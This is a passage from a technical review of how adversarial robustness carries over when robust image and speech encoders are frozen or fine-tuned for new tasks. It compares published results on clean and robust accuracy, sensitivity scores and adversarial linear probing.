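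How much robustness a developer gives up by freezing the encoder depends on how much data they have. With the full CIFAR training sets, they give up a large amount. With a handful of images per class, they may give up none, because adversarial training on the target needs more data than they have.

### A disagreement about clean accuracy

In every transfer that Shafahi and colleagues tried, the robust encoder had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary one. The gap was 11 points from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and only 2 points from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues found the opposite a year later. Both groups fitted linear heads to ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet, so their figures are comparable.

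| Encoder (ResNet-50) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary | 90.49% | 72.84% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, robust at 5/255 | 88.33% | 68.88% |
| Salman and colleagues, ordinary | 78.16% | 55.57% |
| Salman and colleagues, robust at 4/255 | 93.35% | 77.17% |
| Salman and colleagues, robust at 8/255 | 93.68% | 76.70% |

The two papers differ most on the ordinary encoders. Salman's is 12 points below Shafahi's on CIFAR-10 and 17 points below on CIFAR-100, although the architecture and source dataset are the same. For the robust encoders, Salman's is 5 to 8 points above Shafahi's. Salman and colleagues note the conflict in an appendix but do not explain it.

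The quality of the robust source model is a poor explanation, because Salman's network at 8/255 had lower clean accuracy on ImageNet than Shafahi's (54.53 against 59.05 per cent) but gave a better linear probe. The remaining explanation is how each group fitted its heads. Salman's group trained for 150 passes over the data, while Shafahi's appears to have used 50. Salman's group also trained on random crops at varying scales, and froze the encoder's weights but not its batch statistics, the running averages used to rescale its features, so their encoders adapted slightly to the new images. Any of these choices could favour one kind of encoder over the other, but neither paper varies them one at a time, so the cause remains open.

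Another oddity in Salman's results suggests that some of the gain has little to do with robustness. In the widest network, adversarial training at an ℓ2 radius of 0.01 raised linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.81 to 89.90 per cent and left accuracy on ImageNet almost unchanged. The best encoder for CIFAR-10 used a radius of 3, three hundred times as large, so the jump more likely reflects some peculiarity of the one network trained without adversarial training that served as the baseline. The smaller networks show no such jump. In the ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 accuracy climbs fairly steadily with the radius, from 79.61 per cent without adversarial training to 94.77 per cent at a radius of 3, which is harder to explain that way.

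### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues' distinction between robust and non-robust features helps explain why the effect on clean accuracy can be positive or negative. Non-robust features correlate with the correct class, but a small perturbation can reverse them. An ordinary encoder provides both kinds of feature, and a new head trained on clean images uses both. An attacker only needs to reverse the non-robust ones, which is consistent with the near-zero robust accuracy of every ordinary encoder in Shafahi's transfer experiments.

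Whether a robust encoder helps or hurts clean accuracy depends on the new task. If non-robust features still help to predict the new classes, an encoder without them is at a disadvantage. But if those features depend on fine detail that the new images lack, they are of little use to the head, and an encoder with more robust features may do better.

Salman and colleagues found that a robust encoder helped most on the two CIFAR datasets, whose images are blurry once enlarged to ImageNet size. A ResNet-50 trained with a radius of 3 did worse than the ordinary one on nine of the other ten tasks. They suggest that tasks whose classes differ in fine detail need a smaller radius, and illustrate this with an artificial task in which a single pixel determines the class. If the two classes differ in that pixel by less than the training radius, a robust encoder has learned to ignore that difference.

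To test the idea, they shrank the images of all twelve tasks to 32 pixels a side and enlarged them again.

| ResNet-50, clean accuracy | Ordinary encoder | Robust encoder (ℓ2 radius 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, original images | 90.92% | 82.54% |
| Pets, shrunk and enlarged | 53.98% | 69.43% |
| Caltech-256, original images | 82.21% | 75.42% |
| Caltech-256, shrunk and enlarged | 42.73% | 59.79% |

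Without fine image detail, the robust encoder was ahead on all twelve tasks. Salman and colleagues do not treat this result as conclusive, because resolution is only a rough proxy for how fine the differences between classes are. The result explains why the best radius varies so much from task to task, but it cannot explain the disagreement with Shafahi and colleagues, whose ordinary encoder did well on the same enlarged CIFAR images.

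For CIFAR, we can reasonably say only that a robust encoder need not reduce clean accuracy and may improve it. Salman's best robust ResNet-50 beats even Shafahi's strong ordinary baseline. A weak baseline probably inflates the 15-point advantage that Salman and colleagues found over their own ordinary ResNet-50. For detailed images, a large training radius usually does reduce accuracy.

These results don't show how well the classifiers withstand attack, because Salman and colleagues did not attack any of them on the new tasks. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Shafahi's frozen ImageNet encoder was 6 points more accurate than the adversarially trained network on clean CIFAR-10 images, but 30 points less accurate under attack.

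### Robust encoders since 2025

Source models have improved a great deal since these experiments. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, includes an ImageNet classifier with 78.80 per cent clean accuracy and 62.12 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Shafahi's source model had about 27 per cent robust accuracy against a weaker attack at a slightly larger radius. Do better encoders close the gap to adversarial training on the target?

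Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, took a Swin transformer, a more recent type of image network, that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet. They compared a linear head on the frozen encoder with adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network. Their heads also had adversarial training, so the figures probably flatter linear probing compared with Shafahi's. These are the robust accuracies at 4/255:

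| Target task | Attack | Linear head, frozen encoder | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | AutoAttack | 49.3% | 64.6% |
| Dogs | AutoAttack | 52.8% | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10-step PGD | 62.7% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10-step PGD | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Caltech-256 | 10-step PGD | 71.4% | 64.5% |

On Flowers and the two CIFAR datasets, the linear head was again less robust than the fully trained network, but by a smaller margin, reaching 75 to 81 per cent of its robust accuracy. The gap on CIFAR-10 was wider at a perturbation size of 8/255, where robust accuracy was 35.2 per cent with the linear head and 60.1 per cent with full training.

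On Dogs and Caltech-256, the frozen encoder did better than the fine-tuned one. Dogs takes its images from ImageNet and its breeds are ImageNet classes, so the encoder had already learned to tell them apart robustly. Fine-tuning damaged that ability, and clean accuracy was 69.1 per cent afterwards, compared with 91.5 per cent with the linear head. Training a head on Dogs is therefore more like training Shafahi's head for the encoder's own 50 classes than like transferring to a new task. A shortage of training images cannot fully explain when freezing works better, because Flowers has far fewer than Dogs and fine-tuning still did better there.

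*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) agrees with the CIFAR results in a much broader comparison, covering 40 pretrained encoders and six small datasets. It again uses adversarial training on the new task throughout. Its overall score adds up accuracy on clean images, on images with ordinary defects such as blur, and under AutoAttack in three norms. The top three linear probes all used adversarially trained encoders, so a robust encoder is still the right choice if it will be frozen. But the best fully fine-tuned network scored more than 50% higher than the best linear probe.

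Neither of these studies repeats Shafahi's design exactly, which would require training a head on clean images and testing it under AutoAttack. The choice of attack can greatly change the measured robustness. Some researchers have hoped that the encoders of diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise, would be robust without any adversarial training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that a linear head on such an encoder had 81 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61 per cent under 20-step PGD, but 24 per cent under CW and 4 per cent under AutoAttack.

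A more elaborate head did better in that work, reaching 46.0 per cent under AutoAttack. But the method adds random noise whenever it classifies an image, which makes gradients unreliable. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a simple attack that averages over the randomness could reduce that figure to 17.3 per cent. With the noise held fixed, a linear probe on a diffusion encoder was not competitive with robustly trained models. Shafahi's figures look more reliable than these because the PGD and CW attacks gave roughly the same results.

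The closest recent match to Shafahi's design is a speech study by Mousavi and colleagues. They trained heads on clean recordings only, included both baselines, and counted a prediction as robust only if it survived all four attacks, two of which they designed for this kind of classifier. Besides keyword recognition, they tested three other tasks with the Wav2Vec2 encoder.

| Robust accuracy | Ordinary frozen encoder | Robust frozen encoder | Adversarial training on the target |
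|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of a spoken command | 2.7% | 61.0% | 77.5% |
| Identity of the speaker | 0.5% | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| Emotion of the speaker | 0.8% | 26.5% | 38.7% |

On the four tasks, the frozen robust encoder reached 66 to 79 per cent of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training. This is considerably higher than the 39 to 51 per cent in Shafahi's transfers, but the results are not strictly comparable because the data, norm and radius differ. Clean accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with the ordinary encoder on every task, which agrees with Shafahi's ImageNet result for CIFAR-10 but not with Salman's.

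Part of the improvement comes from penalising displacement in every layer of the encoder. Mousavi and colleagues did this because their heads use a weighted mixture of all the layers' outputs, with weights learned for each task. The heads inherited much less robustness when displacement was penalised in the final layer alone, because they still drew on layers that had not been stabilised. Robust accuracy fell from 61.0 to 36.1 per cent on intent recognition and from 26.5 to 9.8 per cent on emotion recognition.

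## When is robustness lost on a new task, and can the loss be predicted?

A frozen robust encoder can keep nearly all its robustness on one new task and none on another. Nern and colleagues saw both outcomes with a single encoder, a Wide ResNet that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They tested it on three tasks: CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels a side; Intel Image, which has 150-pixel photographs of landscapes and streets in six classes; and Fashion-MNIST, which has 28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They enlarged every image to 256 pixels a side, trained a linear head for each task on clean images, and attacked the classifiers with 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 1/255. They repeated the experiment with an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, using 32-pixel images and attacking at the encoder's training radius of 8/255.

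| Encoder and radius | New task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Rise in loss under attack | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 0.14 | 2.75 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 4.14 | 15.7 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 9.4 | 53.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 0.47 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 0.74 | 0.98 |
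| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 0.80 | 2.11 |

The ImageNet encoder did best on CIFAR-10 in clean accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have had no warning of the loss of robustness. The adversarial sensitivity score (the largest feature displacement within the radius, averaged over images) would have been more useful. It was 1.27 on ImageNet, about twice as high on Intel Image, 12 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 42 times as high on Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-100 encoder kept most of its robustness on the new tasks, where its score was at most about twice the 1.0 it had on its own dataset.

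Nern and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the score on the pretraining images with the score on the new images. If both are similarly small, one can reasonably expect robustness to carry over. If the score on the new images is much higher, one should expect to lose it.

### Computing the score without labels

For each image, PGD searches without a label for the allowed perturbation that moves the features furthest from their original position. The search has to start from a random perturbation because the squared distance is at its minimum at the original image, so its gradient there is zero.

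PGD may miss the largest displacement, so the estimate is a lower bound. A high estimate shows that the encoder is unstable on those images, but a low one could mean the search failed. Nern and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the attack settings that gave the highest scores.

The score is most useful before labelled data is available for the new task. Once a head is trained, attacking the whole classifier takes about as much computation as estimating the score and measures robust accuracy directly.

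### Images unlike the training data

Adversarial training makes a network stable on perturbed versions of its training images, but doesn't require it to be stable on other kinds of image. Nern and colleagues attribute the ImageNet encoder's failures to distribution shift, meaning that the new images differ in kind from the pretraining images. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to 256 pixels turns each original pixel into a nearly uniform block of 64 pixels, whereas ordinary photographs have fine detail at that scale. Intel images need less than a twofold enlargement in each direction.

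They tested the effect of distribution shift by corrupting CIFAR-100 images and fitting new heads to the CIFAR-100 encoder, while keeping the classes and image size the same.

| CIFAR-100 images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (8/255) | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 46.8% | 0.835 |
| Strongest random noise | 63.6% | 40.9% | 0.949 |
| Strongest zoom blur | 63.9% | 35.5% | 1.195 |

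Noise and blur lowered clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) by about the same amount, but blur lowered robust accuracy by nearly twice as much as noise did. The difficulty of classifying the altered images therefore doesn't fully explain the greater loss under blur. This is good evidence that a change in the images can reduce robustness by itself, though the effect is far smaller than the ImageNet encoder's collapse.

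In another experiment, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images by different amounts before passing them to the ImageNet encoder.

| CIFAR-10 images enlarged to | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (1/255) | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels a side | 92% | 16% | 15.7 |
| 128 pixels a side | 86% | 57% | 12.7 |
| 64 pixels a side | 64% | 48% | 8.2 |

Enlarging the images less improved robustness a great deal, but it probably also gave the attacker fewer pixels to perturb. The attack seems to act on the enlarged image, which would let the attacker choose 64 pixel values for each original pixel at the largest size and only 4 at the smallest. The number of pixels cannot be the whole explanation, because the attacker had just as many to perturb in the Intel images. It may matter more when an image has no fine detail of its own, since all the fine detail the encoder receives then comes from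 the perturbation. Restricting the attacker to the original pixels would test this.

Shafahi and colleagues also enlarged CIFAR-10 images for a robust ImageNet encoder, and their classifier kept 22.66 per cent robust accuracy at 5/255, compared with 16 per cent in Nern's experiment at a fifth of that radius. Enlargement therefore does not always reduce robustness as much as it did in Nern's experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that Shafahi's attack perturbed the small images before enlargement, which would have left it far fewer pixel values to choose. The encoders also differ, so this is only a guess.

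### From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10: 42.2 or 17.7 per cent?

The two papers' results also differ for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Nern and colleagues report 42.2 per cent robust accuracy, while Shafahi and colleagues report 17.70 per cent. Both used a radius of 8/255, 20 steps of PGD, heads trained on clean images and Wide ResNets of similar size. Clean accuracy was also similar, at 70.9 and 72.05 per cent respectively.

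Much of the difference probably comes from the source encoders. Shafahi's network had 59.87 per cent clean accuracy and 22.76 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Nern's came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, which lists its clean accuracy as 68.75 per cent and its robust accuracy as 31.85 per cent, even under AutoAttack.

The attack Nern et al. used may also have been too weak. With a new head on the same encoder, they measured 46.8 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, 15 points above the AutoAttack figure. The new head could explain some of the gap, but so could the PGD step size of 0.7 times the radius, or 5.6/255, which is coarse enough to overshoot good perturbations. They chose that setting because it gave the highest sensitivity scores, but the setting that moves features most may not cause the most errors. The 42.2 per cent is therefore probably too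 high.

The papers' results agree more closely on what happens during transfer. Among images classified correctly without an attack, the share still classified correctly under attack fell from 70 per cent on CIFAR-100 to 60 per cent on CIFAR-10 in Nern's experiments, and from 38 to 25 per cent in Shafahi's. Most of the gap between the two results was already present on CIFAR-100, before transfer.

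### Tasks that need different features

Two tasks that use the same images have the same sensitivity score, even if one is much more vulnerable than the other. For example, Nern and colleagues adversarially trained a small network to predict the orientation of shapes in simple drawings, then froze its encoder and fitted heads to predict orientation, size, horizontal position and vertical position. The sensitivity score was 2.29 for all four tasks, but the rise in error under attack, adjusted for the size of the head's weights, was 0.10 for size, 0.09 for orientation and 0.02 for each position. A new task can therefore also be less vulnerable than the one the encoder was trained on.

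In classification, a likely reason for such differences is how far apart the encoder places the classes, as with classes D and E earlier. Shafahi and colleagues found a drop in robustness on 50 new CIFAR-100 classes, which fits this explanation, but they did not measure the margins, so it remains a conjecture.

Other work gives it only partial support. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a trade-off between separating classes well and resisting attacks, but its analysis covers individual class scores and does not establish the effect on the final prediction. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* found no meaningful correlation in eight ordinary encoders between robustness on CIFAR-10 and the distances between or within classes.

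A measure that took the head into account did better in that study. It was the angle by which an attack rotated the vector of class scores, divided by the angle by which it rotated the features. This ratio explained between 56 and 85 per cent of the variation in accuracy loss, depending on the dataset. The attack took only a single step, and none of the encoders had adversarial training, so the result may not hold for robust encoders under stronger attacks. Still, it suggests that distances in feature space predict accuracy loss poorly unless one knows which directions the head uses.

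### Attacks beyond the training radius

An encoder may also fail because the attacker uses a larger radius than the one used in training. Nern and colleagues tested this by doubling and tripling the radius for the CIFAR-100 encoder.

| Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 encoder | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.2% | 18.4% | 6.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% | 28.5% | 13.1% |
| Intel Image | 56.8% | 31.4% | 13.4% |

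Some robustness remained just beyond the training radius, but little was left at three times that radius. This decline with radius cannot explain the ImageNet encoder's failures on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, because at the same radius of 1/255 the encoder was stable on ImageNet and lost only 6 points of accuracy on Intel Image.

### How far to trust the score

Nern and colleagues tested the score as a predictor in only six cases, using two encoders and three tasks. The score clearly distinguished the two worst cases but was much less informative about the other four. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, Fashion-MNIST had twice the score of CIFAR-10, yet its robust accuracy was 14 points higher. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels instead of 256 lowered the ImageNet encoder's score by only a fifth but more than tripled its robust accuracy. At 128 pixels, the score was still ten times the encoder's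 score on ImageNet, which would have suggested failure under Nern's rule.

Their bound on the loss is loose, which helps explain this. In the six cases, the loss rose by only 2 to 8 per cent of the bound. It could therefore rise four times as much on one task as on another with the same score and an equally large head. A twelvefold difference in scores is still large enough to be a warning, but a twofold difference is not.

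Small differences in the score are also hard to measure. Nern and colleagues give the CIFAR-100 encoder's score on its own dataset as 1.0 in one experiment and 0.835 in another, a larger difference than the strongest noise produced. Comparing raw scores between encoders is even riskier, because they depend on the scale of the features. The ImageNet encoder had a higher score than the CIFAR-100 encoder (2.75 against 0.98) and also higher robust accuracy (85.3 against 42.2 per cent), though the attack radii differed too. Dividing each encoder's score by its score on the pretraining data removes a common scale factor, but does not account for the new task's margins.

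Another possible predictor is an encoder's robustness on its original task. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* found a close correlation between how much performance encoders lost under attack on ImageNet and how much they lost after linear probing. However, the correlation uses averages over several datasets, so it hides differences between them like the one Nern and colleagues found between Intel Image and Fashion-MNIST. It also did not hold for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel and uses a more complex head. Every encoder lost about three quarters of its segmentation performance under attack, regardless of its robustness on ImageNet.

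### Blur, noise and bad weather

Corruption robustness is resistance to ordinary image defects such as blur, which can also change an encoder's features but aren't chosen to cause errors. It is separate from adversarial robustness, but researchers have also asked whether it carries over to new tasks and whether feature stability predicts it.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, studied nine common changes to images, including JPEG compression, blurring and brightness adjustment. They applied each change to each image at five strengths and found the smallest ball in feature space that contained all the resulting feature vectors. A larger radius means less stable features. Unlike Nern's score, this measure doesn't depend on the units of the features, because the encoders scale every feature vector to length 1. It also doesn't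 require an attack, because the five strengths cover the possible changes well enough.

They then fitted linear heads to DINOv2. Across the nine types of change, the average radius correlated at 0.89 with the loss of accuracy on ImageNet and at 0.93 with the loss on Food101, a set of food photographs. The losses were modest, at most 4.4 points on ImageNet and 9.1 on Food101. These correlations compare different changes to the images within one task, so they help to predict which changes will hurt a given classifier. Nern's score is meant to predict which tasks will fail, which is harder.

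Liu and colleagues also saw an extreme case of the problem that Mousavi and colleagues had when penalising displacement alone. When Liu and colleagues tuned a CLIP encoder only to keep its features stable, the average radius fell to 0.01 and accuracy on clean images fell to 0.16 per cent. With a second penalty for departing from the original features, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 67.99 per cent, almost the same as before tuning. These classifiers matched images to text labels instead of using a linear head.

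Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested corruption robustness on object detection and segmentation, which use much more complex heads. They froze ImageNet encoders and trained new heads for these tasks. Two of the encoders were ResNet-50s trained partly on altered images. One used ANT, which adds noise, and the other combined DeepAugment and AugMix, which alter images in more varied ways. Another encoder, a Swin transformer, had no such training. The table gives the percentage of performance each system lost on corrupted images.

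| Frozen encoder | Detection, noise | Detection, weather | Segmentation, noise | Segmentation, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.1% | 17.6% | 49.0% | 25.7% |
| ResNet-50 with ANT | 21.9% | 16.2% | 17.8% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 16.4% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Swin transformer | 18.0% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 14.3% |

Corruption robustness carried over to both tasks, but how much depended on the type of corruption. Training with noise helped greatly against noise but hardly at all against fog, snow and other weather effects. The Swin transformer did at least as well as the specially trained ResNets in several columns, so the architecture can matter as much as the training.

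Yamada and Otani also tried four of Salman's adversarially trained ResNet-50s. On corrupted ImageNet images, the networks with larger training radii lost more accuracy, so adversarial robustness did not confer corruption robustness. After fine-tuning for detection and segmentation, however, the network with the smallest radius lost the largest share of its performance. The networks with larger radii also performed worse on clean images, so their smaller losses are less impressive. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help corruption robustness carry over, but they retrained every layer in this experiment, so the result may not apply to frozen encoders.

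## Does it help to train the head adversarially or to unfreeze the encoder?

A frozen robust encoder with a head trained on clean images is often much less robust than a model trained adversarially on the new task. A developer who wants more robustness can train the head differently, or unfreeze the encoder and train that too. Changing only the head is less risky because the encoder's features stay as stable as they were.

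### Training the head differently

The simplest change is weight decay, which penalises large weights. When Nern and colleagues moved their CIFAR-100 encoder to CIFAR-10, it cut the rise in loss under attack by more than a third. It helped less where the encoder itself was unstable. With their ImageNet encoder, the rise on Fashion-MNIST fell only from 9.4 to 7.3. Weight decay can't reduce how far an attack moves the features, and it penalises a weight on a stable feature as heavily as an equal weight on an unstable one.

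Adversarial linear probing does distinguish between stable and unstable features. The encoder $g$ stays frozen, and training looks for the head weights $W$ with the lowest loss on perturbed inputs:

$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(W g(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Suppose an encoder produces two features, both equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the head predicts "cat" when their weighted sum is positive. An attacker can shift the first feature by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 2. Both features classify clean data equally well, so clean training may give each a weight of 1. A cat's sum is then 2, which the attacker can reduce to −0.2. Adversarial probing favours a head that uses only the first feature. If that feature has a weight of 1, a cat's sum is 1, and the attacker can reduce it only to 0.8. But if the attacker can shift both features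 by 2, they can change the prediction whatever the weights are.

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) tried adversarial probing on both robust and non-robust encoders, using two transformer image networks, ViT and Swin. The robust encoders were adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255, while the heads were trained and tested at 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step PGD.

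| Robust frozen encoder | New task | Head trained on clean images | Head trained adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% / 21.9% | 84.2% / 37.3% |
| Swin | Caltech-256 | 85.0% / 47.1% | 81.8% / 54.5% |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | 89.6% / 19.9% | 84.4% / 35.8% |
| ViT | Caltech-256 | 82.9% / 32.7% | 79.4% / 48.2% |

With robust encoders, adversarial probing raised robust accuracy by 7 to 16 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points. It barely helped with ordinary encoders, which gave the head no stable features to use. The supplement to *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* lists robust accuracies between 0 and 1.62 per cent for these encoders, including a CLIP encoder trained on far more data. Clean accuracy was also poor, for example 42.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary Swin.

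Adversarial probing also loses much of the computational advantage of linear probing. To train a head on clean images, a developer can run each image through the encoder once and store the features. But the worst perturbation depends on the current head, so adversarial probing must attack the whole network again for every batch, even though it updates only the head.

### How much robustness is inherited?

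Hua and colleagues compared linear probing with five methods that change what the encoder computes. Full fine-tuning trains every weight. The other four train the head and a small number of other weights. Adapters are small trainable modules inserted after each layer. LoRA adds a trainable low-rank matrix, which has few free parameters, to some of the weight matrices. Bias tuning trains only the constants that each encoder layer adds, and prompt tuning gives each layer some extra trainable inputs.

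They applied each method twice to the same robust encoder, once with clean images and once with adversarial ones. Clean images give a network no new reason to resist attacks, so they took the robust accuracy after clean training as inherited and any further gain as newly trained. These are the robust accuracies for Swin at 8/255:

| What is trained | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Caltech-256, clean training | Caltech-256, adversarial |
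|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 21.9% | 37.3% | 47.1% | 54.5% |
| Head and prompts | 14.6% | 57.4% | 11.5% | 53.1% |
| Head and biases | 7.1% | 56.9% | 0.8% | 52.4% |
| Head and LoRA | 13.5% | 56.9% | 1.5% | 50.3% |
| Head and adapters | 4.3% | 55.7% | 3.9% | 52.7% |
| Whole network | 0.9% | 59.1% | 0.2% | 49.1% |

On Caltech-256, the head-only classifier inherited 47.1 of its 54.5 points, while the fully fine-tuned network inherited almost nothing by this measure. Even training only the biases on clean images removed nearly all of the encoder's robustness, so limiting training to a small number of weights does not preserve it.

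However, the measure understates how much robustness carries over from pretraining under full adversarial fine-tuning, because clean fine-tuning destroys robustness that adversarial fine-tuning might have kept. When Hua and colleagues used adversarial fine-tuning on Caltech-256, they reached 34.8 per cent starting from an ordinary Swin and 49.1 per cent starting from the robust one. Much of that 14-point difference must come from the robust pretraining.

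### When is the adversarially trained head enough?

Hua and colleagues then tested Swin on five datasets with AutoAttack, adding CIFAR-100, Stanford Dogs and CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They used 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the others. The last column gives results for their own method, which starts full fine-tuning from an adversarially trained head instead of a random one.

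| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Radius | Adversarial head, frozen encoder | Full adversarial fine-tuning | Same, from an adversarially trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 26.6% | 54.9% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 18.4% | 31.8% | 32.7% |
| CUB | 4/255 | 40.4% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| Caltech-256 | 4/255 | 65.7% | 62.6% | 70.4% |
| Dogs | 4/255 | 73.5% | 42.5% | 73.5% |

The frozen encoder beat ordinary full adversarial fine-tuning by 31 points on Dogs and by only 3 on Caltech-256, but lost by 28 on CIFAR-10. The breeds in Dogs are all ImageNet classes, whereas CIFAR-10 images are blurry and the attack radius used on them was twice the encoder's training radius.

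The results on Dogs isolate the effect of the radius. Doubling it to 8/255 cut the frozen classifier's robust accuracy from 73.5 to 30.9 per cent. At the smaller radius the frozen classifier had beaten every method that started from a random head, but at 8/255 adapters, LoRA, prompts and bias tuning all did better, with 32 to 36 per cent. Hua and colleagues conclude that a linear head gets its robustness mainly from pretraining, so it is weak beyond the pretraining radius. This is plausible, but the methods differ less than the frozen classifier's drop suggests. It lost 58 per cent of its robust accuracy and the other methods lost 47 to 53 per cent, although all of them were trained at 8/255.

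The method in the last column, Robust Linear Initialization, has two stages. Adversarial linear probing first trains the head with the encoder frozen. Adversarial fine-tuning then continues from that head, training either the whole network or a small set of weights. Without the first stage, the head starts with random weights, so the encoder's first updates have little to do with the task and can damage good features.

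Across five datasets and four fine-tuning methods, the first stage raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.9 points and robust accuracy by an average of 2.4 points under PGD and 3.5 under AutoAttack. (One of the paper's captions swaps the clean and PGD gains.) Full fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement, gaining 8.7 points under AutoAttack, while bias tuning gained 1.0.

Even the gain for full fine-tuning comes largely from Dogs; without that dataset, the average gain falls to 3.1 points. On Dogs, the fine-tuned network matched the frozen classifier it started from in clean accuracy and in AutoAttack accuracy at both radii. The second stage therefore added nothing measurable there, and the 31-point gain came from avoiding the damage caused by fine-tuning from a random head.

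Starting full adversarial fine-tuning from a head trained on clean images gives part of the benefit of starting from an adversarially trained head, with less computation. On Caltech-256, accuracy under PGD after fine-tuning was 49.1 per cent with a random initial head, 52.9 per cent with a clean-trained one and 55.4 per cent with an adversarially trained one.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

Adversarial fine-tuning needs a lot of computation, so a developer may prefer to unfreeze the encoder and fine-tune it on clean images. Nern and colleagues found that this can destroy or improve robustness. They again used an attack radius of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

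| Encoder | New task | Robust accuracy, frozen | Robust accuracy, fine-tuned | Sensitivity score, frozen | Sensitivity score, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2% | 3.9% | 0.98 | 8.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% | 40% | 2.11 | 6.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 56.8% | 7.5% | 1.05 | 6.86 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.8% | 38.4% | 15.7 | 12.6 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 63.5% | 53.2 | 9.0 |
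| ImageNet | Intel Image | 85.3% | 85.8% | 2.7 | 3.8 |

The clean loss does not directly optimize for stability. If an encoder is already very stable on the new images, fine-tuning can improve clean accuracy by making it sensitive to fine details that adversarial training had trained it to ignore. This probably happened to the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose from 70.9 to 94.2 per cent, and the sensitivity score rose ninefold.

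The ImageNet encoder was not very stable on enlarged CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images to begin with, so fine-tuning could not reduce its stability much. Fine-tuning adapted the encoder to these images, and its sensitivity score on Fashion-MNIST fell by more than four fifths. On CIFAR-10, the score fell by only a fifth while robust accuracy more than doubled, so fine-tuning probably also moved the classes further apart. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.4 to 98.6 per cent.

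The difference in radius also matters, because a network may withstand a perturbation as small as 1/255 without being robust to larger ones. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned a robust ImageNet encoder on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked it at 8/255, its robust accuracy was only 0.9 per cent. The improvement that Nern and colleagues saw at 1/255 therefore gives no reason to expect robustness at larger radii.

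Fine-tuning the ImageNet encoder on clean images, starting from a clean-trained head, raised robust accuracy further, to 44.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 73.9 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, the same method left only 1.4 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A good starting head reduces the early damage to the features but does not stop clean training from making them less stable later.

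Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked this process in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned an ordinary ViT on clean images, using seven methods and five datasets, and attacked it at 1/255 throughout training. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy typically rose to about 25 per cent by step 400, then fell to about 10 per cent as training continued. They suggest that the network first adapts its general features to the task and later picks up non-robust features that raise clean accuracy a little more. Stopping early might therefore preserve some robustness. They did not test adversarially trained encoders, which start with much more robustness.

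### Penalising drift from the robust features

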